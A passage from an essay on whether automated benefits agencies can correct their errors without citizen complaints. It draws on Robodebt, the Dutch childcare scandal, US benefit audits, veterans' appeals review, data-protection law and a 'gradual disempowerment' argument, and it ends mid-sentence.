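Sources differ on the number of adverse rulings. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a parliamentary transcript, the minister Bill Shorten attributes a count of 424 to the commission. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* gives 431 from the commission's report, along with 114 rulings that accepted averaging. The commission issued a corrected report four days after the original, which may account for the difference. Carney counts about 210 rulings that called the scheme unlawful. This count may be lower because a tribunal member could cancel a debt for lack of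 evidence without ruling on the scheme. The department did not appeal the adverse rulings.

The rulings against the government stayed private because it did not appeal the cases it lost. The tribunal heard benefits cases at its first level in private and did not publish the decisions. A government appeal would have moved a case to the second level, where the hearing and ruling would have been public. Department lawyers were supposed to refer significant legal errors to Social Services, which could then decide whether to appeal, but they made no such referrals until mid-2018. Carney thinks the failure to appeal was deliberate. The commission found that the failure to appeal protected Social Services from publicity.

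According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the appeals branch told the commission that she had not read Carney's March ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year. That is about 33 per person, although the staff had other work. But her branch had compiled summaries of the Robodebt rulings, and in April and May 2017 she sent them to the department's chief lawyer, who could have acted on them. The May version included Carney's ruling, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal.

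The number of reversals alone would have caused little alarm, since some 430 reversals among 794,000 debts prove an error rate of at least 0.05%. The reasons for the rulings were far more informative. An argument that averaging cannot prove a debt applies to every debt that rests on averaging alone, so officials needed to read only one such ruling to see that the whole scheme was in trouble.

### Correcting a case and correcting a system

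When Human Services lost at the tribunal, it usually did what the tribunal had ordered for that claimant, such as getting payslips and recalculating the debt, but it went on averaging everyone else's earnings. This corrected individual cases, but systemic correction would also have required finding everyone else the tribunal's reasoning applied to, stopping use of the method and reopening the old cases.

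Correcting individual cases can even help an agency avoid correcting the system. Refunds and write-offs came to $1.751 billion, or about $2,200 per debt. At that average, conceding 430 cases would cost under $1 million, whereas a public ruling against averaging put the entire sum at risk. An agency that wanted to keep the scheme would therefore do best to concede to anyone persistent enough to reach the tribunal, because those people are the most likely to get the rule overturned and each concession removes a potential test case.

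In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, which publishes its rulings and can bind the government. Government lawyers advised that she had good prospects. The department reduced her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. Ministers announced on 19 November that they would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. Amato's case ended with a court declaration that averaging had been insufficient.

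The government settled a class action in 2020 and refunded about $746 million to 381,000 people. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation after claimants argued that the original settlement was too small, and the Federal Court approved this in June 2026. The government had budgeted for Robodebt to save $4.8 billion, but the scheme saved about $406 million and cost $971 million.

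A systemic correction can also leave out some people with the same problem. Britain's Universal Credit has a rule much like the calendar-month rule. In 2020 the Court of Appeal sided with four mothers who were sometimes paid their monthly wages twice in one assessment period, and the government changed the regulations for people paid monthly. A woman who was paid every four weeks lost her case the following year. Carney uses the phrase "too big to fail" for the argument against wider change, which was that Universal Credit would be too expensive to rebuild.

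### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority's benefits office paid childcare benefit in advance and settled up after the end of the year. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and if a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, the office often reclaimed the entire benefit. For example, a parent might receive €10,000 towards a €12,000 nursery bill and have receipts for only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. A proportionate rule would treat her as having paid for €11,500 of care and let her keep ten twelfths of that, or €9,583, so she would repay €417, whereas the benefits office would demand the full €10,000.

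Tens of thousands of parents got into difficulty, and many objected. In 2014 the benefits office stopped payments to several hundred families who used a childminding agency it suspected of fraud. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report, *No Power Play but Fair Play*, examined the treatment of 232 of them. The office had stopped paying before establishing what any individual parent had done wrong, and it took far too long to decide their objections. The Ombudsman recommended an apology and compensation. A lawyer inside the office had also concluded in March 2017 that these parents deserved compensation, but her superiors ignored her advice. The families had to wait until November 2019, when an advisory committee backed compensation. Parliament learned of the lawyer's memo only in 2020.

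Parents who went to court did no better. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the office could reclaim a proportionate amount, although the statute had not changed. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

On appeal, Australia's tribunal found the error and the department ignored the finding, whereas the Dutch court shared the benefits office's mistaken view of the law and upheld its decisions. A manager who judged the office by its record in the highest court would have thought it was doing well. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reversal counts have this weakness.

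Pressure from journalists and two persistent members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, led to a parliamentary inquiry. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament, which had passed the harsh law. The government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister's party came first again in the election two months later. In May 2019, Australian voters had likewise re-elected the government responsible for Robodebt while the scheme was still running. Neither election was mainly about benefits, so the results don't show that voters approved of what either government had done.

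Software played a smaller part than the affair's reputation suggests. From 2013 the benefits office used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that its use was unlawful and discriminatory. Staff were not told why an application had scored highly, so they began with a suspicion whose basis they could not check. The model influenced whom the office investigated, but it did not determine that a parent with a missing receipt must repay everything. The investigation of the 232 families began with a fraud team's suspicion of their childminding agency.

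### Accountability sinks

The economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for cases in which a rule or process determines the decision and nobody within reach can change it. For example, an airline employee at the gate who tells you that your seat has gone did not write the overbooking policy, cannot change it, and has no way to pass your complaint to whoever wrote it. Davies does not regard every sink as a deliberate attempt to avoid blame, since organisations need rules and staff could not do their jobs if they had to answer personally for each one.

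Davies drew on Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to organisations. One of Beer's starting points was the psychiatrist Ross Ashby's principle that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are situations that call for different responses. Beer called the number of possible situations variety. Averaging illustrates the principle. If a person either works or does not work in each of 26 fortnights, there are 2²⁶ possible years, or about 67 million. At a fixed wage, an annual total shows only how many fortnights the person worked, which leaves 27 possibilities. More than ten million different years contain exactly 13 fortnights of work, and the software would treat them all alike. No improvement to the website could have fixed this, because the tax figure did not show which fortnights the person had worked.

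Every organisation has to discard information, so Beer wanted urgent signals to have a way around the normal hierarchy. He called these signals algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. In Cybersyn, the system he designed for Chile's nationalised industries in the early 1970s, a factory had a set time to fix a problem before the alert went up a level. On paper, Australia's duty to refer significant rulings was similar. But the lawyers who had to refer them worked for the department that a referral would embarrass, and nothing happened automatically if they failed to do so.

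If these scandals happened because an accountability sink kept complaints from people with enough power to act, we would expect officials to have acted once the information reached such a person. If they did not, the term labels the scandals without explaining them.

| Signal | Did it reach someone who could change the system? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's letter and press reports, 2016–17 | Yes, the minister | Better website, same averaging |
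| Australian tribunal rulings, 2017 | Partly, through summaries sent to the chief lawyer | Individual debts corrected |
| Outside lawyers' draft advice, August 2018 | Apparently not | Nothing |
| Solicitor-General's advice, September 2019 | Yes, the minister, after five weeks | Averaging stopped within two months |
| Dutch Ombudsman's report, 2017 | Yes, ministers and parliament | No compensation until late 2019 |
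| Dutch parents' appeals | Yes, the highest administrative court | Strict rule upheld until October 2019 |

The draft advice of 2018 is the clearest example of a warning that was received and not acted on. Carney had published an article criticising the scheme, and the article and another tribunal ruling led staff at Social Services to ask a law firm whether income averaging was permissible. The firm said it was not. The department paid the invoice but never had the draft finalised, and the commission accepted that the more senior officials who denied knowing about it had not been told. A year later, with a court case pending, the Solicitor-General gave advice with much the same conclusion, and that advice ended the scheme.

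The theory of broken links does not explain the minister's response in early 2017 or the Dutch government's response to its Ombudsman. In both cases, ministers had the information and the power to act on it, but they rejected it. Calling the whole of Robodebt an accountability sink makes ministers' decisions look like an accidental result of how the government was organised.

Another of Beer's sayings, that the purpose of a system is what it does, has the opposite problem. Taken literally, it implies that the purpose of Robodebt was to lose the Australian government $565 million, when the government introduced it to save money.

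The concept better explains what officials do once they know what their superiors want. The commission concluded that the department's chief lawyer did not recommend independent legal advice because she knew the executives didn't want it. People stopped sending unwelcome messages, so nobody had to block the channel. If this is right, redesigning the channels will help only when somebody outside the department controls at least one of them. Australian reforms since 2023 have tried to address this problem.

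### Was the technology incidental?

Many people who have studied Robodebt would see politics as the main cause. Paul Henman argued in 2025 that it "was not a techno-failure", and blamed a public service too eager to please ministers. The Australian Government said in its response to the commission that ministers of the former government bore ultimate responsibility. That response came from the rival party, but the evidence supports much of it. The savings target and the legal warning both came before the software. An early version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases, also relied on averaging. After the department hired many more people to help claimants, averaging still accounted for between 52% and 66% of debts.

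The political explanation is even stronger in the Dutch case. Parliament passed a strict law, and after a fraud scandal in 2013 it demanded tougher enforcement. Officials then applied the law harshly, and judges allowed it. A paper-based benefits office with no risk model could have done nearly all of this.

Even Carney thinks it a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making, since it was little more than an existing data match with the human investigation removed. But that investigation had kept false debts rare. A compliance officer who rang the employer of the woman in the example would have learned that she had left her job mid-year. Removing such calls made the scheme cheap enough to run on hundreds of thousands of people, and ministers could not have promised the savings otherwise.

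Both explanations can be right. Officials ignored the complaints because of political choices, and automation greatly increased the harm that followed. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, staff would have completed about 53,000 reviews in the 32 months between Carney's first ruling and the end of averaging. In early 2017, when the commission says the scheme should have been abandoned or drastically revised, about 99,000 people had averaged debts from the online system. The final number was 526,000. Leaving aside the smaller manual phase, about four in five of the people harmed received their first false debt after the government had been told what was wrong.

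## Whether audits, data and legal duties can replace complaints

An automated agency may not need citizens to report its mistakes. Its software can store every input, the version of the rule it applied and the result, so staff can re-examine any decision, including overpayments and decisions that nobody contested. Because software repeats a mistake exactly, staff who find one fault can search the database for other decisions with the same fault, which they could not do with a caseworker's paper files. If agencies did this routinely, the fourth premise, that no other source supplies the missing information, would be false.

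### How a random audit works

A random audit has five steps.

1. Auditors list every decision from a given period, whatever its result and whether or not anyone objected.
2. A computer draws some of them at random.
3. Investigators establish the facts afresh, by asking the claimant, her employer or anyone else who knows, and work out what the decision should have been.
4. Auditors calculate the share of wrong decisions and its margin of error.
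5. Staff trace each mistake to its cause, search the records for other people it affected, and correct those cases too.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, audits 1,000 and finds 60 wrong. The estimated error rate is 6%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so probably between 4,500 and 7,500 decisions are wrong. If 25 of the 60 errors were overpayments, about 2,500 people received too much, and hardly any of them would have complained. The margin depends almost entirely on sample size, so an agency with ten million decisions could estimate its error rate about as precisely by auditing 1,000.

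Random audit therefore avoids the problems of both too few and too many complaints, since its estimate does not depend on whether 700 people appeal or 22,000. It is worse at finding rare faults. If a fault harms 100 people out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of missing all of them. On average it includes one, which looks like an isolated error. If a fifth of the 100 complained, the agency would have 20 letters describing the same problem. Auditors can draw extra cases from small groups, such as people with two employers, but they first have to suspect a problem there.

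### What audits of unemployment claims found

The US Department of Labor tested this method on denied unemployment claims in 1997 and 1998. Five states each sampled about 200 denials of each of three kinds. Monetary denials go to people who seem not to have earned enough to qualify, separation denials concern why someone left a job, and nonseparation denials cover other conditions, such as being available for work. Investigators reviewed the records, interviewed claimants and contacted employers.

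| Type of denial | Wrong at first | Still wrong after appeals and reconsideration | Still wrong after the agency's own corrections as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 16.0% | 16.0% | 11.2% |
| Separation | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Nonseparation | 15.0% | 14.1% | 12.9% |

Appeals and reconsideration corrected about 22% of the wrong separation denials, 6% of the wrong nonseparation denials and none of the wrong monetary ones. These are rough measures of *s*, the share of wronged people who contest a decision and win, which can't be calculated from complaint figures alone. The results count against the claim that institutions relied on voice, because most of these errors went uncorrected years before chatbots existed. An agency that learned so little from appeals would lose little if people stopped filing them. However, the count covers only five states and doesn't show whether the few successful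 appeals taught officials something about the causes of the errors.

The pilot also tried a cheaper check, in which reviewers rated the handling of the same separation and nonseparation denials from the agency's file alone. They passed 92 of the 224 denials that the full investigation found wrong, and failed about a quarter of the correct ones. The rating was meant to judge the quality of the process, so it was not a pure test of accuracy. Even so, the result should worry an agency that plans to audit its software by rereading its own database. The file may lack evidence that the program never received, such as a payslip that would have changed the decision.

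Nationwide testing of denied claims began in August 2001. According to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, states now draw random samples every week, for a total of 150 denials of each kind a year, and record the cause of each error and who was responsible for it. With 150 cases and an error rate of 15%, the margin for one state is almost six points either way, so the sample can reveal a very large rise in errors but not a small change. *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023), by the workers' rights group NELP, reports that 45% of monetary denials in New Mexico in 2020 were wrongful.

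The national rates of wrongful denial in 2020 were 17.7% for monetary denials, 10.3% for separation and 13.1% for nonseparation, close to those in the five pilot states more than 20 years earlier. The comparison is rough, because the pandemic made 2020 unusual and the two sets of states differ, but two decades of measuring wrongful denials did not make them rare. Audits overcome inaction only if someone is required to act on the results, and in 2025 NELP's *Workers Denied* was still urging people to use those results to find the sources of wrongful denials and to review what state agencies had done about them.

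Auditors also need claimants to talk to them. In the 2024 figures, investigators completed reviews of about 98% of the sampled denials, but they did not interview the claimant in 56% of the monetary cases, 50% of the separation cases and 41% of the nonseparation cases. They can often get the facts from an employer, but when only the claimant has them, a person who ignored the agency's first letter may well ignore the auditor's.

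The sample also excludes people who never received a formal refusal. Some ask at a counter, hear that they probably won't qualify and don't apply, and others never ask because they assume the same. The samples may have missed Michigan's false fraud findings for a similar reason, since many were demands for repayment sent to people who had stopped claiming.

The programme's history shows that agencies prefer to check payments rather than denials. Nearly every state had to test the accuracy of its payments from 1987. A pilot that year found many wrongful denials, but the department gave priority to other projects. The United Auto Workers union, NELP and the department's own inspector general kept asking for denials to be tested too, but this took 14 years. The audits of denials therefore exist partly because people complained.

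### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

Complaints are supposed to improve decisions as well as find errors. The best test of whether internal review improves decisions comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears American veterans' challenges to decisions about their benefits. A veteran who loses there can go to a separate court, which may remand the case, meaning send it back for the Board to decide again.

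Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, studied nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases from 2003 to 2016. Throughout that period, a computer randomly selected 5–10% of the judges' draft opinions for review. Full-time attorneys checked each one and wrote to the judge if they found a legal error, so the judge could correct the draft before it went out. The stated aims were to measure accuracy and reduce remands. Because the selection was random, any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed cases would be the effect of the review. Reviewed cases were appealed and remanded about as often as unreviewed ones, and the large number of cases made these estimates precise.

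Ho and colleagues conclude from the Board's internal records that the programme probably failed because of how it was designed. The Board published the share of drafts without errors as its accuracy rate, so each mistake that reviewers recorded made the Board look worse. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford institute where Ho works, reports that the published rate was 91–95% for more than a decade. Yet when veterans appealed cases in which reviewers had found no error, the court sent back nearly three quarters of them.

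The Board kept the same approach after the study. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and that a majority of the office's attorneys had to agree on each one. Judges could then ignore the reviewers' advice, and nobody checked whether they had made the corrections. Under the Board's newer appeals procedure, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts in fiscal year 2022, or 8.1%. Even if judges had followed every memo, they would have changed only about one reviewed decision in twelve, which helps to explain why the reviews had so little effect on remands.

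The court's figures do not mean that three quarters of the Board's decisions were wrong, because veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal and many remands come from settlements between the parties, not a judge's ruling. About three quarters of the recorded reasons for remand were that the Board had explained its decision badly, which doesn't prove that the veteran deserved the money. But the reviewers clearly applied a much more forgiving standard than the court. David Ames, a co-author who used to run the review office, called the accuracy rate "an essentially arbitrary number".

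Human judges make the Board's decisions, and they can ignore a memo. The same review might have worked much better on software, because a correction to the code applies to every later case. But automation would not have changed the Board's motive for finding few errors. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the reviews to reassure Congress, and that accuracy needs a combination of outside intervention, oversight by people with a stake in the decisions, and internal management.

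### Errors that auditors share

An auditor who checks the file of the part-time worker whose wages come every four weeks will mark the cut in her payment as correct, because the software applied the calendar-month rule properly. Auditors normally judge decisions by the institution's own rules. US unemployment audits, for example, use each state's law and written policy. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about content moderation, where the people who measure accuracy share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are measuring. Reviewers of appeals share them too, but the decision to object comes from outside the institution, so the worker can object to the rule itself even when officials have applied it correctly.

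Data are more useful for measuring a problem that somebody has described than for deciding what counts as a problem. A determined analyst could find the calendar-month problem without the claimant's letter, since a search for people with steady wages whose benefit collapses once a year would list everyone affected in minutes. But the analyst would first have to think of running that search, and then see the result as a fault rather than as the policy working normally. A benefits database contains thousands of odd patterns, most of them harmless or intended. In her letter, the claimant points to one of them and explains why it leaves her unable to pay the rent.

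Complaints can also expose a faulty audit. The number of successful appeals sets a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, and an audit sets a probable maximum. The Board's own reviewers drew and checked the 2022 sample, and from their results the Government Accountability Office estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the Board's 23,529 decisions under the newer procedure may have contained errors. If the court had found errors of the same kind in 3,000 of those decisions, the estimate would have been too low. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, when an audit is sound, the minimum from appeals rarely exceeds the audit's maximum. A minimum above the maximum therefore points to a bad audit or mismatched records, and does not by itself show that decisions have got worse.

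### Rights to notice, explanation and a human reviewer

Legislators have mostly tried to protect complaint by giving people rights against automated decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations have to tell people about such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent to justify automating the decision, people can demand a human reviewer, give their side and contest the result. Benefits agencies usually rely instead on a national law that authorises the automation, and people's safeguards then depend on that law.

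Carney considers notice fundamental because people cannot use the later protections without it, but it helps only if it comes early enough and gives them enough information to act on. The experienced barrister who helped to challenge Robodebt in court did not know how it worked in detail. Carney also notes that, in Australian and EU law, a prediction that only flags someone for investigation doesn't count as a decision. On that reading, a right to contest decisions would not have covered the risk scores that led Dutch officials to investigate particular parents.

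The EU's AI Act adds a right for people to have explained to them the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them. Its high-risk list includes systems that judge eligibility for public benefits. These provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for such systems until as late as December 2027. Even on the original timetable, the right would have been in force for only four months by December 2026, too little time to show whether it works. It would probably not have helped the people accused under Robodebt or through Michigan's software, since lawmakers did not intend the Act to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people.

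Britain has made it easier to automate decisions while keeping the right to contest them. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows software alone to make most significant decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes such decisions must tell the people concerned, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. These provisions took effect in February 2026. Since June 2026 organisations have also had to make it easier to complain about their use of personal data, and they must acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

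All three laws are aimed at silence. They would have helped people in Indiana, who knew they had lost a benefit but could not find out why. But the laws can make overload worse. If a fifth of the people who received Robodebt's 20,000 notices a week had used a right to a human reviewer, staff would have faced 4,000 requests a week, about ten times as many files as they had checked each week under the old manual system. An agency with that many requests will be tempted to let reviewers approve the program's decisions after a quick look. Even a careful reviewer who applies the calendar-month rule to one case will reach the same answer as the program, so these rights do little about inaction on a bad rule.

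### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's reforms try more directly to make officials act on what appeals reveal. Carney tested them by imagining a government scheme identical to Robodebt except that it was legal. He asked whether people would learn that software was involved, whether they could get their own cases corrected, whether one correction would help everyone else, and whether the government would stop the scheme.

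From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs for decisions with significant effects, but they need not explain how the programs work. The government also rejected the royal commission's recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so crucial details could stay hidden again.

Carney is fairly favourable about individual cases. The new Administrative Review Tribunal can publish anonymised reasons for its rulings and send important cases to a senior panel. If it uses these powers, a department can no longer keep its defeats private by declining to appeal. The tribunal finalised 4,358 social security cases in its first eight and a half months, and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July 2025. Claimants must still go through an internal review first, as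 they did in the Robodebt years, when very few cases reached the old tribunal.

The reform aimed at inaction requires the tribunal's president to report systemic problems to ministers, departments and the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body. A department then has three months to say what it has done, but nobody can force it to fix the problem. The first report, in December 2024, was about government computers that allocated earnings wrongly when the fortnight someone worked overlapped two benefit fortnights. The error produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. In March 2025 the council decided not to hold an inquiry.

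That was a poor start for the new procedure, but officials suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly after a tribunal ruling in 2024, whereas their predecessors had continued Robodebt through hundreds of adverse rulings. Parliament eventually settled the matter with a retrospective law and a compensation scheme that Carney calls arbitrary. He also uses the case to argue against laws that match the strength of protection to the level of risk, as the EU's AI Act does. The error in any single fortnight was small enough to look low-risk, and only the accumulated total was large.

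In another case, the tribunal had no appeal to pass on. In April 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel the payments of jobseekers who had broken certain requirements, but the software went on cancelling them automatically. The tribunal did not detect the error, and the responsible department took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. A duty to pass on what appeals reveal does not help with errors that nobody appeals, so Australia still needs some form of audit.

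Carney concludes that the reforms have restored redress for individuals but neglected systemic harm. He wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints, and full access to the algorithms used in welfare. The royal commission had suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for such decisions, but gave few details. Carney has little faith in consulting claimants before a launch, because ministers who hope to save billions will not publicise the plan before the budget.

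An outside regulator would avoid the conflict of interest that the Board of Veterans' Appeals has in assessing its own work, but formal independence is not enough. Australia's Ombudsman was outside the department, yet his office left strong powers unused and kept its doubts about Robodebt's legality out of its reports.

### Making one complaint serve many people

mySociety is more concerned with overload, and its answer is to make each submission useful to more than one person. It divides dealings with public bodies into three kinds. A claim for a benefit mainly helps the claimant. A report of a pothole, or an information request whose answer everyone can read, helps other people as well. In a dispute over a planning application, one side's success is the other's failure.

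The proposal is to handle as many dealings as possible in a way that also helps other people. On mySociety's website WhatDoTheyKnow, people make freedom of information requests in public, so the next person with the same question can read the answer instead of asking again. Making it easier to ask then adds to the stock of answers, which removes some of the need to ask. A benefits agency could do the equivalent by treating the first few complaints about the calendar-month rule as a reason to change it for everyone. If 1,000 people a year challenged the rule separately, they would use up half the capacity of the hypothetical agency that can review 2,000 appeals. If the agency changed the rule after ten challenges, it would have 1,990 reviews left for other people.

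This works only if the agency is willing to change the rule, so it relieves overload only where somebody has already overcome the agency's inaction. mySociety wants an ombudsman better able to seek collective remedies, and statistics on what people are asking for, which would help identify the rules that cause the most trouble. Limited money may still force governments to ration when more people claim what the law entitles them to, and mySociety asks them to do so openly, by criteria that suit the purpose of the service. The Information Commissioner's Office gives priority to complaints with a public benefit, and the British Academy, which funds research, chooses partly at random among applications above a certain score. A lottery is reasonable for research grants but much harder to defend to a claimant who is legally owed the payment.

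mySociety thinks that AI-written submissions in planning disputes and other contests only raise costs for both sides. It would replace the exchange of objections with a collaborative process, but it reports no trial of one and gives no detailed design.

The idea is easiest to apply to tribunal rulings, which can be published without the claimant's name. If the tribunal had published its first rulings against income averaging, later claimants could have cited them, and the government could not have kept losing cases without the public knowing. Few claimants would search a database of rulings, but a chatbot can do it for them in seconds. Real rulings would also help them more than the invented ones that courts and councils now spend time refuting.

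## Whether automated institutions drift over the long run

Hirschman asked whether managers would learn of a lapse in time to repair it. If officials receive fewer alerts, or act on fewer of them, more faults will remain uncorrected from one year to the next while new ones appear. How bad an agency eventually gets depends on how fast faults appear and how fast officials fix them.

### How faults accumulate

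A fault here means a rule, a piece of code or a misreading of the law that keeps producing wrong decisions until somebody changes it. Suppose an agency acquires *n* new faults a year and corrects a share *c* of those outstanding at the start of the year. If *S*ₜ is the number outstanding after *t* years, then

*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *c*)*S*ₜ + *n*.

The stock of faults stops changing once corrections match arrivals, so it settles at *n*/*c*, and the average fault lasts 1/*c* years. With 20 new faults a year, an agency that corrects half of its faults each year will have 40 outstanding, and each will last two years on average. An agency that corrects a tenth will have 200, and each will last ten years on average.

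If the correction rate drops from a half to a tenth in an agency that has 40 faults, the stock of faults rises toward a new level of 200, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each year, so *S*ₜ = 200 − 160 × 0.9ᵗ.

| Years after the drop | Faults outstanding | Faults corrected in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 |
| 1 | 56 | 6 |
| 5 | 106 | 11 |
| 10 | 144 | 14 |
| 20 | 181 | 18 |
| Eventually | 200 | 20 |

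The last column would mislead a manager. Officials correct 20 faults a year before the drop. That number falls to four, then climbs every year until it is back near 20, but by then the agency has five times as many faults as before the drop. An annual report that counted only repairs would seem to show one bad year and then decades of progress.

Losing complaints might not cut the correction rate so sharply. If complaints and appeals accounted for 30 percentage points of the original 50% rate, and auditors, courts and staff for the other 20, losing all complaints and appeals would raise the stock of uncorrected faults to 100. Software may also create fewer faults than people do. At a correction rate of 10%, though, new faults would have to fall from 20 a year to four to keep the stock at 40.

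These numbers are invented, and agencies don't seem to publish *n* or *c*. The model also treats all faults as equal. A fault like Australia's income averaging can harm hundreds of thousands of people, while another might cost ten people a pound each. If officials repair the worst faults first, the 200 left over may do less harm than 200 average ones would. An agency that replaces its software removes many old faults at once and introduces new ones.

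The least realistic assumption is that *c* stays constant. As faults accumulate, they harm more people, who may protest until ministers act, as they did over the A-level grades. In that case *c* rises with the stock of faults, and the drift slows or reverses. But if officials can repair at most 15 faults a year and 20 arrive, the stock keeps growing by five a year.

The model also makes recovery look too easy. In the model, if *c* went back to a half, the stock would fall from 200 to 60 in three years. In a real agency, claimants will have thrown away their payslips, and the people who wrote the code will have left.

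Officials may correct fewer faults because they no longer hear about them, or because they do hear but have no reason to act. The evidence on these two explanations comes from very different places.

### Complaints in communist Bulgaria

Communist governments had captive users on a national scale and no competitive elections, so they needed other ways to learn what people thought of them. Their archives, now open in much of Eastern Europe, show how leaders interpreted complaints. In *What the Party Wanted to Know*, Dimitrov (2014) draws on about 2,000 files from the Bulgarian Communist Party's research centre on public opinion. He argues that complaints were the party's main source of information on how people felt they were being governed. Its leaders used them to find policies that officials were carrying out badly, track corruption and judge how far people trusted the regime.

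In a 2023 interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Dimitrov explained why the leaders valued complaints. People who ask for a flat or an unpaid pension have no reason to hide their dissatisfaction, whereas people who suspect the police are watching may pretend to be content. The secret police in several countries also collected jokes about the regime, and one Bulgarian report even included people's dreams, but analysts didn't know what to make of them.

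Dimitrov found in the archives that complaints fell as the regimes approached collapse in 1989, though he had expected them to rise. Party insiders saw the decline as a sign that people had lost trust. People who no longer expected an answer stopped writing and eventually protested in the streets. Dimitrov found the same idea in China, where the senior official Xi Zhongxun, father of the current leader, held that more complaints meant more trust.

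A benefits agency would normally read a fall in complaints as a sign of fewer mistakes. Bulgaria's leaders in effect attributed such a fall to a drop in *s*, the share of wronged people who object successfully, rather than in *F*, the number of wrong decisions.

Evidence from one-party Bulgaria is an imperfect guide to how people complain to a tax office in a democracy. Bulgarians had no opposition party or free newspaper to turn to, so a drop in letters to the authorities meant a drop in nearly all the complaints they could safely make. A British claimant who gives up on an agency's complaints form may be writing to her member of parliament instead. Many of the Bulgarian letters also asked for things officials could choose to grant, such as housing, whereas an appeal is a claim that a decision was wrong. Complaining about political matters in Bulgaria could also bring reprisals, which few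 people fear when they query a tax bill.

The insiders' interpretation is not proof either. Bulgaria was heading into an economic crisis in the 1980s, and people may have stopped asking for flats because they knew none were available. The idea that people complain when they expect an answer does carry over. Soss found much the same among American welfare clients, who live in a country with free elections.

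Bulgaria and China also received few complaints from areas where ethnic minorities lived, and struggled to recruit informants there. Dimitrov argues that the governments repressed these minorities and forced them to assimilate partly because they knew so little about them.

Good information did not save the regime either. According to Dimitrov, the Bulgarian leadership knew in great detail how unpopular it was, but the economy was growing too slowly to buy people off, and people were no longer frightened enough for selective repression to work. Matovski (2024), in *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, a review of Dimitrov's later book, adds that the leader, Todor Zhivkov, even knew about the plot to remove him. Reading the security services' reports on public discontent had emboldened the plotters.

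The correction rate depends on more than information. An agency could have a perfect list of its faults but no budget to rewrite the software, or the legislature could refuse to pay the arrears.

Dimitrov's research also bears on whether automated monitoring can replace the information people volunteer. He found that China, despite its cameras and automated reading of messages, still relied on large numbers of human informants because the automated data rarely showed what a person intended. He said this in March 2023, and language models have since become much better at interpreting text. Even so, a model that reads every message in a country will miss grievances that people don't put into words.

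### Why a state would care

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think that governments could lose the motive to correct mistakes even if they knew about all of them. They argue that people influence their governments deliberately, through votes, consultations and protest, but also because states depend on them to pay taxes, work, serve as soldiers and police, and mostly obey the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence matters more than people realise and is hard to notice "because we have never seen its absence".

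The historian Charles Tilly linked the growth of more inclusive government to rulers' need for their subjects' resources. States had reason to build schools when they wanted skilled workers, and to extend the vote when they needed a willing army. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse an order.

Advanced AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI did most of the work, governments would collect most of their revenue from the companies that owned it. Software could replace many of the officials who now bend a rule or refuse to apply it. Police could use AI to predict unrest and stop it early. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and help interpret existing ones, and they would risk less by ignoring voters' complaints. This could happen without any scheming by the AI systems, because governments compete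 with one another and automation saves money.

In the terms of Clark and the Golders' game, Kulveit and colleagues predict that *L*, the value to a government of keeping a citizen, will shrink for nearly everybody at once. Most people with jobs would then be in the same position as the part-time worker with the calendar-month problem, whose benefits agency would lose nothing if she left.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, reproduce a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood that shows how quickly one of the ties could loosen. The most that a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of national income, is

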